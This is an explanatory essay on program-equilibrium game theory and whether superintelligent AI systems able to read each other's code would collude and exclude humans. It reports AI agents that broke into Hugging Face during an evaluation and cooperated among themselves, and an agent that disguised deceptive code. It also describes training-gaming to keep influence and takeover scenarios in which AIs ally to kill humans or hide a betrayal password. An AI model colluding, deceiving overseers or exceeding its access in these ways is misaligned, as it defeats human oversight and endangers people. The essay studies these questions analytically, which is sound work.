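To study what happens when programs know something but not everything about each other, Duclaux and colleagues computed the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight small programs and the same payoffs as before. Four of the programs were CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. The other four decide by checking how the opponent treats simple programs such as CooperateBot and DefectBot.

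Transparency here means the fraction of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes. Picking out one of eight equally likely programs takes three yes-or-no questions. A transparency of one third therefore gives as much information as the answer to one of them, such as whether the opponent is in the first half of the list.

The paper tests two kinds of signal. With a behavioural signal, two programs are harder to tell apart if they act alike against the eight opponents. With a code signal, they are harder to tell apart if few edits would turn one's source code into the other's. The table gives the lowest transparency at which an equilibrium with full cooperation exists.

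| Caution level | Behavioural signal | Code signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Full cooperation becomes possible abruptly as behavioural transparency rises. At a caution level of 0.8, both players defect in every equilibrium when transparency is 0.47, but full cooperation is possible at 0.48, which is about as much information as the answers to almost one and a half yes-or-no questions. More cautious programs need more information to cooperate. At a caution level of 1, they need complete information, because any weaker signal leaves some probability on every program in the list, including those they would defect against.

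Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. To find out which equilibrium the programs would reach, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which programs that earn more than average become more common. At or above the threshold, every population became fully cooperative. Below it, the populations ended up defecting, except in a few narrow ranges where they kept cycling and both players cooperated only about 20% of the time.

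DupocBot seems to matter most for this result. It survived in all 1,000 simulations with full transparency. CooperateBot usually survived alongside it, although DefectBot would easily exploit a population made up only of CooperateBots. But adding two programs to the list, including one that cooperates with every program except DupocBot, kept 2.5% of the populations from reaching full cooperation.

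### What eight toy programs can show

The sharp thresholds depend partly on an open mathematical question, which is whether some proofs are short enough for DupocBot to find. The answer affects its results against two of the other programs, and the table assumes that the proofs are too long. If they are short enough, full cooperation is still possible at high transparency, but there is no single threshold. In that case, at the higher caution levels, cooperation becomes possible over some ranges of low transparency, then impossible, then possible again as transparency rises.

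The thresholds also depend on how the programs use their beliefs. In these experiments, any signal with transparency above zero makes the opponent's actual program the most likely one. A program that responded only to the most likely opponent would therefore act as if it had full transparency. The programs in the experiments need transparency well above zero because they add up probabilities and compare the total with a caution level. A threshold such as 0.48 is specific to this rule and isn't a general measure of how much information AI systems need.

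Both players also know the complete list of eight programs, and the transparency scale treats all eight as equally likely. A superintelligence would have no such list for its rival, which could be running almost any program. The experiment does show that cooperation can start well before complete knowledge, and that how much knowledge is required depends on how much risk each side will accept. But Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more information always helps, since having more information also changes what the programs do. They expect advanced language models to cooperate more when the models know more about each other, and suggest that people who have AI systems check one another should pay attention to what those systems can learn about each other.

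### Cooperating with similar programs

Systems can sometimes cooperate when all they know about each other is a single number. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and four coauthors study programs that learn only how much they differ from their opponent in how they make the decision at hand. A simple program of this kind cooperates if the difference is no greater than some threshold, and otherwise defects.

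In one of their examples, the difference between two programs is the gap between their thresholds. Each program receives this gap plus a random error between 0 and 1. If A's threshold is 0.5 and B's is 0.75, the gap is 0.25. A cooperates if its error is at most 0.25, which has a 25% chance of happening, and B cooperates if its error is at most 0.5, which has a 50% chance.

If both players choose a threshold of 1, both always cooperate, and neither gains by changing their threshold. Suppose A lowers its threshold to 1 − *d*, where *d* is at most one half, in order to defect more often. The gap is now *d*. A cooperates with probability 1 − 2*d* and B with probability 1 − *d*. With the usual payoffs, A expects

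3(1 − *d*) − (1 − 2*d*) = 2 − *d*.

For example, when *d* = 0.1, A cooperates 80% of the time and B cooperates 90% of the time, and A gets 1.9 instead of 2. If A becomes more willing to defect, it also becomes less similar to B, so B defects more often too.

Other equilibria involve less cooperation. In one, both players choose a threshold of 0.5 and cooperate only half the time. The amount of cooperation also depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 point and the other player gains 2. If the errors follow a bell curve, both players choose the same threshold in every equilibrium, and it is no higher than the middle of the curve. They therefore cooperate at most half the time.

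The same work includes a folk theorem showing that, with a suitable measure of difference, players who see only a 0 or a 1 can support every outcome that full access to each other's code would allow. The players agree on a pair of programs. The signal is 0 if both have submitted what they agreed on and 1 otherwise, and each program punishes the other player if it sees a 1. CliqueBot uses the same method but compares the programs itself. The players need very little information, but whoever produces the signal has to know exactly which programs they submitted. Oesterheld and his coauthors suggest that a mediator could provide the signal. A mediator between superintelligences would face the same verification problem that the systems were trying to avoid.

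Similarity may still help the players choose between equilibria. In a symmetric game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and with a reasonable measure of difference, the best equilibrium is unique and gives both players the same payoff. This makes the fair deal the obvious choice, whereas other program games also allow lopsided deals. But AI systems with unequal resources wouldn't be in a symmetric game.

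Learning to cooperate in this way is hard, even though a cooperative equilibrium exists. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* also describes experiments in which neural networks took turns learning the best response to each other. Networks that started with random weights usually ended up defecting. Networks reached partial cooperation only if the researchers had first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to randomly generated opponents.

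### Reading programs in practice

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the top three programs ignored the code and played randomly, because attempts to analyse it had failed so badly. Oesterheld instead remembers an early tournament whose winner included friendly-looking words in its code and then defected. He may have had a different contest in mind, or one of the accounts may be wrong. In both accounts, though, programs that tried to read their opponents lost to programs that didn't.

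Language models read code much better than those programs did. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, collected 239 programs that play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They asked models to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To make sure the models weren't relying on helpful names, the researchers also prepared one version of the programs without comments or descriptive class names, and another with almost every name replaced by a meaningless string.

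The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right on 87.6% of the original programs, 88.0% of those without comments and class names, and 84.2% of the scrambled ones. It was therefore following the logic of the code, not just recognising famous strategies by name. Some weaker models improved greatly when told to reason step by step, including one that rose from 40% to 80% on the original programs. Models were less accurate on programs that make random choices.

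Even in its best result, o4-mini made about 29 mistakes on 239 programs. The task was also easier than verifying a rival, since the programs averaged 76 lines and the opponent was as simple as possible. Newer models would probably do better, but their own decision procedures are far more complex than these short Python programs.

### What language models do with each other's code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other. All the agents used the same language model, Kimi-K2, but had different instructions. Some had to maximise their score, some had to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some could deceive their opponents. In each of ten stages, an agent read its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one. The new program then played ten rounds and could read the opponent's current code while running.

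The programs relied heavily on each other's code in the first stage. Afterwards they relied on it much less and mostly responded to what the opponent had done in earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they also became simpler, because the agents discovered that variants of tit for tat worked well. The agents still paid attention to each other's code, but they had shifted from having their programs read it during play to reading it themselves between stages. A language model judged that more than 90% of the strategies written after the first stage showed a clear connection to the opponent's previous program.

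These games are therefore limited evidence that programs can cooperate through code-reading alone. Repeated play already gives players a reason to cooperate, and in this experiment it largely removed the need for programs to inspect each other. The same problem affects a smaller test in which another model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote pairs of programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar opponents. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves, and in 305 of the 306 cases where both had cooperated in the previous round. But they played 20 rounds against each other, and their instructions suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so they may not have needed to detect similarity.

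Some agents also tried to make their code misleading. In the Coin Game, two players move around a grid and pick up coins. Any coin is worth 1 point, but if a player takes a coin of the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. One agent with permission to deceive planned a program that would predict its opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simpler strategy. In the finished program, the agent left out the decoy but kept the prediction and gave its parts harmless-sounding names. Such tricks probably wouldn't fool a careful reader of a short program, but hiding a plan would be easier in a much larger one.

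Deceptive agents didn't do much better than their opponents overall, and cooperative agents lost only moderately to agents that tried to exploit them. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which successful types of agent become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones. In the Coin Game, agents that simply maximised their score took over.

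### Strategies written in plain English

Glass used short documents in ordinary English as strategies instead of code. One player, called the dictator, received 60 units and had to either split them equally or keep everything, and the recipient had no say. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and decided what the dictator's strategy would do. Each of the nine strategies played dictator against all nine, including itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

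| Strategy | Shares with | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | cooperators who are not overly generous | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Conditional cooperator | anyone who follows a norm of reciprocity | 56.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | anyone who seems cooperative or kind | 55.6 |
| Universalizability | anyone whose copies would share with each other | 55.6 |
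| Intelligence | anyone whose decisions depend on the recipient in a complex way | 52.9 |
| Generous | everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | nobody | 40.4 |

Strategies that shared with some players and not others did best, while always sharing and always taking did worst. The payoffs favoured this result because Glass assumed that each extra unit is worth less to a player than the one before. A dictator who shares loses 0.68 points, and the recipient gains 3.43, so the gain from one more partner who shares makes up for the loss from about five acts of sharing. If half the units were worth less than half as much as all of them, the selfish strategy would win instead.

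GPT-5.6 Sol made the same choice as the first model in 79 of the 81 cases, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 78. Unlike CliqueBot, these strategies can recognise each other even when their wording is completely different. But this depends on how the judge interprets them. When Mirror meets its copy, each should share if the other would, so mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule. FairBot resolves the same circularity through Löb's theorem, whereas the language model in this game resolved it by reading Mirror as a cooperative strategy. The cooperation therefore came partly from the model's charitable interpretation.

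The documents also can't be deceptive, because the judge carries them out exactly as written. Even so, understanding each other did not always lead players to cooperate. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, because Generous rewards selfish players by sharing with them. Chivalry takes from anyone who would take from Generous. Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both reward cooperation and punish selfishness, but they take from each other because they treat Generous differently.

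### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents have also cooperated outside such games. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, published its findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Duclaux and colleagues find the agents' cooperation puzzling because some of it seemed irrational for the individual agent, such as ending its own run to get information for others.

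But agents can share information without reading each other's code, and these agents also came from the same company. A shared origin can help agents cooperate because those with similar decision procedures can predict each other fairly well without studying each other. They are also more likely to want the same thing, in which case they don't need a binding commitment.

The incident therefore suggests that AI agents can cooperate without verifying each other, but it isn't evidence that they can inspect each other's code. It also doesn't show that Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences, which have different goals, could cooperate just by exchanging messages.

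## Whether readable systems would agree, and against whom

According to Premise 1, AI systems that can verify one another well enough to commit would gain more from a deal among themselves than from fighting each other or siding with humans. Verification alone doesn't establish this, because the systems would still have to agree on one deal out of many, prefer it to a fight, and have some reason to leave humans out.

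### Too many possible deals

Under Tennenholtz's folk theorem, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium if each player does at least as well as the worst the others could force on it. If humans could take part as a player with a readable program, these outcomes would include an equal division between humans and AI systems, a lopsided one, and mutual defection. They would also include outcomes that are terrible for people, because the worst that superintelligences could force on humans may be death. Yudkowsky's equilibrium, in which the systems cooperate with each other but not with humanity, is one of many. The theorem gives no reason to expect it over the others, although he calls it natural and obvious.

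At least in the Prisoner's Dilemma, systems don't all need the same method to cooperate. Oesterheld's 2022 note compared four programs: DupocBot, PrudentBot, the ε-grounded FairBot, and a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Any two of them can cooperate, and every such pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it doesn't cooperate with any of the four.

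PrudentBot needs an adjustment for this to work. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.05 cooperates with everyone at least 5% of the time, including DefectBot. Oesterheld therefore relaxes this test, so that the opponent only has to defect against DefectBot with at least some minimum probability. If the minimum is 95%, the two programs cooperate and get 2 points each. If it is 99%, PrudentBot always defects and its opponent defects 95% of the time, even though both designers wanted cooperation.

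### How reading can destroy cooperation

Some rules that sound generous or sensible fail even against their own copies. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies this to human institutions as well as software. Two organisations might cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict a betrayal. Each would defect if it became confident that the other was about to. They resemble two CupodBots, which defect against each other if their search limit is large enough. If the organisations open their records to each other, predicting a betrayal can cause one. Critch and colleagues suggest that institutions should adopt DupocBot's rule, "cooperate once we know that they will", before they let others see how they work.

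They describe another program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though the rule looks like a reasonable precaution and the program cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot. Logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its first half is false, so a proof that both copies defect would also prove the statement each copy is looking for. Finding that proof would make them both defect, and the version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that a proof short enough for them to find exists.

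People are bad at predicting such results. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what two DupocBots would do, about 95% wrongly expected defection, even after discussing it in small groups. Superintelligences would presumably predict the outcome correctly and choose their rules accordingly. Misprediction is a greater danger with earlier systems, which might become able to read each other while still following rules that people or training had given them.

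Games with more than two actions add another difficulty. Critch and colleagues extend the Prisoner's Dilemma with a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting than defecting and does more harm. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2 points, mutual defection 1 and mutual encroachment 0. A sensible program would aim for mutual cooperation, settle for mutual defection if that failed, and encroach only as a last resort. In 2022 they left open how to build such a program with limited proof searches. The program has to establish that the search for the best deal has failed before both sides can fall back on the next one, and real negotiators would need many such fallbacks.

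### Demands, threats and the race to commit

The Prisoner's Dilemma also differs from most bargains in that both players like the same cooperative outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a game in which the players prefer different ones. Two AI assistants, A and B, have to agree on a time for their employers to meet. A's employer prefers slot 1 and B's prefers slot 2. Both employers would rather meet in slot 3 than not at all.

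| | B picks slot 1 | B picks slot 2 | B picks slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks slot 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A picks slot 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| A picks slot 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose A expects B to submit a program that insists on slot 2 unless A's code reads "always slot 1". This is a plausible choice for B, since the program takes advantage of anyone who yields and avoids a clash with anyone who never will. A's best reply is to submit "always slot 1" and collect 3 points. But B might have submitted "always slot 2" instead. If A thinks B will give way with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* from insisting on slot 1 and can get 1 for certain by accepting slot 2, so A insists whenever *p* is above one third. If B reasons the same way about A, both insist, the meeting never happens and both get 0. Each program can read the other perfectly, but by then neither player can change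 what it submitted.

In this model, both players submit their programs at the same time. If A could submit "always slot 1" earlier and B could read it before writing anything, B would accept slot 1, because 1 point is better than none. Whoever commits first gets 3 points and the other gets 1, so both have a reason to commit early. But a system that commits early knows less about its rival and is more likely to make a demand incompatible with its rival's. Being able to read the other side's code can be a disadvantage here, since A gains from committing first only if B reads A's program and responds sensibly.

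A system can also use a readable commitment to make a threat. Suppose A and B both want a resource worth 100 units, and A submits a program that will destroy it unless B lets A have 80. B can read that A isn't bluffing, so B must choose between 20 and nothing. B could protect itself by first committing to reject any offer below 50. If A reads this in time, it has no reason to make the threat, because A would lose its own share by carrying it out. If neither reads the other's commitment in time, the resource is destroyed. The same ability to make binding commitments that allows cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma also makes this outcome possible.

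DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a partial remedy: programs that can renegotiate. Each program contains a default, such as "always slot 1". Before acting, it works out what would happen if both sides followed their defaults. If the result would be wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they choose that instead. In the scheduling game, both might replace any clash with slot 3 and get 1 point each. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player loses nothing by being willing to renegotiate, provided the player is certain that the other program won't treat it worse for being willing.

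The players still have to name the same improvement, which could bring back the original disagreement. To avoid this, each program can list every outcome it would accept and let the list depend on the other player's program, so that the two can pick from the overlap. Under a similar assumption about punishment, each player is then guaranteed at least the lowest payoff it could receive in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. In the scheduling game, this guarantees each player 1 point. A fair coin toss between slots 1 and 2 would give each an average of 2, but DiGiovanni and colleagues show that players may get no more than the guaranteed minimum.

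For superintelligences dividing up resources, this result could guarantee them nothing. It is efficient for either system to take all 100 units, because the other can gain only if the winner gives something up. The lowest efficient payoff for each side is therefore 0. Readable systems can avoid some kinds of waste, but this work doesn't show that they will always divide a prize without a fight.

### Would smarter systems find a deal anyway?

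Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to overcome such problems. In a 2022 online discussion with the engineer Eric Drexler, he argued that if twenty entities far smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it would be arrogant to think people could prevent it. The systems might use a strategy no human has thought of, though he doubted they would need one. Each could consider the range of systems it might be dealing with and cooperate if it expected enough cooperation in return. Duclaux and colleagues' programs with caution levels follow a simple version of this rule, but mutual defection remained an equilibrium for them however much they knew about each other.

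The argument is strongest where the systems have one obvious way to do better together, and weaker where they disagree about the terms. The two scheduling assistants both rank any meeting above none, but they fail to schedule one because each is trying to get the better slot. More intelligence would help them find agreements, but it would also help each look for ways to get more out of the other.

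In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler writes that people who worry about collusion usually imagine that all the smart systems form a cohesive "them" facing weak humans. He disputes this picture because he thinks intelligence doesn't have to belong to an entity with its own plans. Many systems could each do a limited job, such as proposing a design or looking for its flaws, without pursuing any goal beyond that job.

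According to Drexler, collusion is easier among a few similar systems that can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and succeed even if some of them refuse to take part. The opposite conditions make it harder, such as having many different systems or a plan that fails if even one refuses. The agents in the Hugging Face incident met several of the conditions that make collusion easier, since they came from one company and could pass information to each other. Their cooperation is therefore consistent with Drexler's list, but it is little evidence of how systems would behave if people had deliberately kept them different and apart.

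In the 2022 discussion, Drexler said that ruling out a promising approach would take something close to a theorem. Yudkowsky replied that nobody would produce a formal proof, because some possible set of twenty superintelligences would surely contain one that betrayed the rest. He also accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weak systems could design and help build strong defences in advance, so that more dangerous systems' later plans would have little effect.

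By this point Drexler and Yudkowsky were arguing about different systems. Drexler claims that people could build some arrangement of very capable systems that doesn't collude, while Yudkowsky's item 34 is about systems that already have long-term goals of their own. Both claims could be true, and the outcome would then depend on which kind of system people build and how long they have before somebody builds the other kind. One participant found Drexler convincing about large, carefully designed groups but expected collusion to become almost certain between just two unrestricted superintelligences.

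### Training systems to compete

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who designed FairBot, thinks Yudkowsky pays too much attention to what AI systems would want. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, points out that developers don't have to give an AI a reason to compete. They can train many versions and keep those that compete well, for example the ones that raise convincing objections to other systems' proposals. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts a network step by step towards whatever scores better. A system that let its rivals win would score badly, so training would change it even if it might have preferred a deal with them.

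Christiano thinks Yudkowsky's argument needs both of two claims to be true, and that Yudkowsky moves back and forth between them. The claims are that AI systems will cooperate with each other, and that the competitive behaviour people can check and train for won't work as a restraint. Christiano adds that he may have misunderstood what item 35 was responding to.

He also doubts that reading code will matter much when AI systems first begin to cooperate. He expects early systems to be so messy that they will have to judge each other, and even themselves, by watching behaviour and using the same tools as human researchers. But he accepts that Yudkowsky may be pointing to something that matters in the long run.

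In his list of agreements with Yudkowsky, Christiano himself accepts a point that weakens the training argument: above some level of ability, systems with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so is a good way to keep their influence. A system could compete fiercely while training rewards it, then stop once it has more to gain by stopping. Training for competition may work well for systems that can't tell when their behaviour still affects their future training, or that don't plan that far ahead, but it gives much less assurance about the superintelligences in item 34.

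### Two systems that both want the universe

Participants in the 2022 discussion also disputed whether two systems with different long-term goals have anything to agree on. One argued that if each wants to rebuild the universe in its own way, whatever one gains the other loses, so any alliance would last only until one was strong enough to overpower the other. A second participant, whose replies Yudkowsky endorsed, countered that if humans might switch both systems off, for example, both would prefer to kill the humans and toss a coin to decide which gets the universe.

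The table compares two ways of scoring the possible outcomes, with system 1's payoff first.

| Outcome | Each system only wants the universe for itself | Zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|
| System 1 gets the universe | 1, 0 | 1, −1 |
| System 2 gets the universe | 0, 1 | −1, 1 |
| Neither gets it | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| They toss a fair coin for it | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

In the zero-sum game, each system values the destruction of both the same as an even chance of winning everything, because the other's success is as bad for it as its own is good. A system that only wants paperclips gets nothing if it is switched off and nothing if another system turns the universe into staples, so it gains from an even chance of winning. Yudkowsky said that at least one of two systems might have a reason to betray such an alliance only if their goals were exactly opposite, and that creating such a pair would take far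 more control over an AI's goals than training a neural network gives people. The first participant replied that this would be easy, since one system could maximise paperclips and the other minimise them. The second participant disagreed that it would be easy.

The first participant then conceded that the middle column isn't zero-sum but denied that the third outcome was realistic. In his view, somebody always wins in the end, and a war on Earth would use up a negligible part of a galaxy's resources. If he is right, the payoffs always add up to 1, and a coin toss is worth no more than an even fight. His conclusion also depends on each system valuing every additional unit of resources equally. If the value of a share *x* is √*x*, as in the earlier example of paperclips and staples, half the universe is worth about 0.71 to each system, while an even chance of all of it is worth only 0.5. Both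 would then rather divide it than fight, even if fighting used up no resources.

For equally matched systems that do value every unit equally, how well they must be able to verify a deal depends on how dangerous it would be to fight. Let *d* be the probability that a fight leaves neither in control. Each expects (1 − *d*)/2 from fighting. If they agree to toss a coin instead, but each thinks there is a probability *c* that the other will cheat and take everything, each expects (1 − *c*)/2. The agreement is better only if *c* is smaller than *d*. If *d* is 20%, the agreement is still better when each thinks there is a 19% chance that the other will cheat. If *d* is 0.1%, each must be more than 99.9% sure that the other won't.

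The prediction that every alliance will break up once one side is strong enough also assumes that the systems can't bind themselves. If they built a joint successor that controlled both sides' resources, neither could turn on the other. If they can't build one, AI systems may find it harder than people do to enforce their agreements. In the discussion under Dai's 2019 post, the commenter who thought AI systems might be unpredictable to each other also pointed out that humans have bodies. This makes it difficult for them to hide from a government or stay anonymous, so others can usually punish a person who breaks an agreement. A program that can copy itself to computers anywhere in the world could be very hard to find after breaking one. This would also make agreements with humans harder to enforce, so it is a reason to expect fewer deals of every kind.

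### Why humans would be the ones left out

The participant who saw a zero-sum game also questioned whether the AI systems would all be on one side. To a system that wants paperclips, humans are just another party with different goals. With two AI systems and humanity, he thought humans were as likely to ally with one of the systems as the systems were to ally with each other. Humans belong to two of the three possible pairs, so if each pair were equally likely, they would probably be included.

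But the parties are unlikely to be equally strong. Suppose A and B each hold 45 units of resources and humans hold 10. If war breaks out, each side's chance of winning equals its share of all resources. The losers lose everything they had. Half of it is destroyed, and the winners divide the other half in proportion to what they held before. The table shows what each party expects to end up with.

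| | A | B | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No war | 45 | 45 | 10 |
| A and B fight humans | 42.8 | 42.8 | 5.5 |
| A and humans fight B | 34.9 | 32.6 | 7.8 |

If A has to side with either B or humans, it does better to side with B, because B is the more dangerous enemy. A is therefore more likely to ally with B than with humans, even though nobody in this example can read anyone's code and the AI systems have no special sympathy for each other. But A and B do better still by leaving humans alone, as long as all three can rely on the peace.

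This changes if humans are worse at defending their resources than their share suggests. Suppose they still hold 10 units but have only a 1% chance of winning. A and B then expect about 47 units each from attacking them together, which is more than the 45 they get from peace. Humans are therefore safest while they are hard to defeat or can offer something the systems can't take. They are in most danger when they own a lot and can no longer protect it, which may well be their position once superintelligences exist. Yudkowsky argues instead that humans would be left out because they can't model the systems well enough to join their deals, but in this example humans' weakness is enough to exclude them.

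Some of the systems might also side with humans. The same participant thought it unrealistic that developers would build twenty superintelligences without making at least one of them care about people to some degree. If systems could verify each other's goals, those that cared about people could find each other more easily and form an alliance. The mistakes in what they wanted for people might partly cancel out. For example, if one wanted to preserve humans but remove their capacity for pleasure, and another wanted to preserve them and increase it, an obvious compromise would be to preserve humans and leave that capacity unchanged.

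He compared this to the democracies in the Second World War, which he thought formed the stronger alliance because their aims were closer to their own people's and to each other's. Another participant objected that the Soviet Union did much of the fighting that won the war in Europe, and that democracies often work with autocracies when it suits them. The history is at best mixed evidence that parties choose allies for their values. The argument also works only if the systems that care about people are strong enough to matter to the others. Otherwise, they could be outvoted or defeated along with the humans they wanted to protect.

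## Why humans are said to be unable to take part

Yudkowsky's reason for expecting superintelligences to exclude people would apply even if people still had something to bargain with. Humans are at a disadvantage in dealing with a superintelligence because they can't read its decision procedure, can't show it their own, and act slowly.

Yudkowsky argues mainly that humans can't take part because they can't read superintelligences. In his 2022 discussion with Drexler, he said that superintelligences can consider a range of systems they might be dealing with and model how each would think. Humans can't model superintelligences well enough to do the same, and he called this ability "a requirement on being able to join an LDT coalition" (LDT is logical decision theory). He added that people with that much insight wouldn't need to play several AI systems off against each other, because they could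 negotiate with one, or build one that they knew would cooperate.

Slowness matters most when parties race to commit. Two AI systems might settle a deal in seconds, while a government needs weeks to consider an offer. The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, warns that fast AI decisions could force humans to decide quickly too, which makes mistakes more likely. But carrying out a deal can take much longer than agreeing on it. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, factories need nearly a year to make the chips for the joint successor. People could also announce their terms in advance or let an AI representative negotiate, but none of this helps if they can't tell whether the other side will keep its word.

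### The AI in the box

Soares's *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* gives a fuller version of the argument about reading. In its example, a human keeps an AI that wants only paperclips in a locked box, and the AI offers half the universe in return for its release. The human doesn't fully understand the AI but guesses there is a 50% chance that it will keep its promise. The offer is then worth a quarter of the universe on average, which may be more than the next AI would give.

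Soares thinks a human who opens the box for this reason gets nothing. Many treacherous AIs would look the same to the human, who would release them all on the same reasoning. Keeping the promise therefore doesn't make release more likely, and the AI would lose half its paperclips by keeping it.

How well the human has to judge depends on the size of the share. Suppose the human releases an AI that would pay with probability *a* and an AI that would betray with probability 1 − *a*. If the promised share is *s*, an AI that pays expects *a*(1 − *s*) of the universe, and one that betrays expects 1 − *a*. Paying is better only if

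*a* > 1/(2 − *s*).

If the AI has promised half the universe, *a* has to be above two thirds, but if it has promised only 1%, *a* has to be above about 50.3%, so people with very little insight might still get a small share.

Soares considers an even smaller request, a single star system, and still expects the AI to refuse. In his view, what matters is whether people's decision about this particular AI depended on what it would really do, not how often they judge AI systems correctly in general. A superintelligence could review how the human had inspected it, see that the human never examined the part that mattered, and conclude that its later choice had made no difference to the human's decision. He guesses that it could become as sure of this as we are that 75 coin tosses won't all land heads.

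A commenter accepted his argument when the share was half the universe, but not when it was tiny. The commenter thought AI systems with their own goals were somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of their resources on what living people want. Even then, they might first kill huge numbers of people in a conflict. Neither side can test its estimate, and the smaller the share, the more certain the AI has to be before betrayal is worthwhile.

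An AI that would keep its promise has good reason to make itself readable, but Soares argues that it has an even stronger reason to seem readable while hiding something. It could hide a password in an obscure component and cooperate only with parties that find it. Another superintelligence would find the password and could safely make a deal, but a human might understand most of the AI's mind, miss the password and be betrayed. The component might also scare off some parties that could otherwise have read the AI, but Soares doubts that their trade would be worth half the universe.

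People who could rule out such tricks might not need the bargain. Soares argues that if they could verify that an AI would keep a complicated promise, they could also verify that a system would help them unconditionally, and build that one instead. This doesn't quite follow, since people can sometimes check a design they couldn't have produced. Soares answers that they could then keep the paperclip AI switched off unless it supplied the code of a new AI that they could verify, one that would spend 99.9% of the universe on human goals and 0.1% on paperclips.

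### Parfit's hitchhiker

People can't publish their decision procedures as code, but others can still predict what they will do. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is stranded in the desert without cash. A driver who is very good at judging people will take him to town if she expects him to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. Once he is safe, he will have no selfish reason to pay. The driver can tell whether he is the kind of person who would pay anyway, and she leaves him in the desert if he isn't.

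The hitchhiker doesn't show the driver a program or have to read her mind, and she doesn't have to judge him perfectly. If he values his life at $1 million, the fare is 0.1% of that. By the formula above, he then does better as someone who pays even if she is right just over 50% of the time, as long as she rescues only those she expects to pay.

A superintelligence might predict people far better than the driver does, using records of their behaviour or scans of their brains. That makes humans' inability to publish their code a much smaller obstacle than their inability to read an AI. A whole society would be harder to predict than one person, because a later government might not keep an earlier one's promises.

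Being predictable can also hurt humans. Soares expects that an organisation, not a careful individual, would hold the key to the AI's box, and would eventually release the AI because a competitor was close behind. An AI that foresees this has no reason to offer anything. It can defect against humans, as PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates whatever its opponent does.

The hitchhiker's predictability also solves only one of the two problems of trust. The driver acts first, so she needs to predict what the hitchhiker will do. An AI that gives people a cure now in return for something later is in her position. But if people release an AI and then wait for their half of the universe, they are in the driver's position, and they can't predict whether the AI will keep its side of the deal.

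### When only one player can simulate the other

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to find out what the other will do. In its main example, Alice has $100,000 and is considering letting a company's AI manage it. If she trusts the AI and it cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes everything. For $7,000, Alice can first run a copy of the AI and then trust the original only if the copy cooperates. The table gives the payoffs in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

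| | AI cooperates | AI defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks away | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates first | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the third row, the company does better by defecting if Alice trusts it, so she walks away. Simulation helps, but it can't make cooperation certain. If Alice were sure that the AI would cooperate, she would save the $7,000 by trusting it without simulating it, and the company would then have a reason to make it defect.

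In one equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time, while Alice simulates it five times out of six and otherwise trusts it blindly. With a 7% risk of losing $100,000, blind trust costs her $7,000 on average, the same as simulating. Defecting earns the company $150,000 one time in six, or $25,000 on average, the same as cooperating. Alice gains $16,250 on average and the company $25,000, so both do better than if she walks away.

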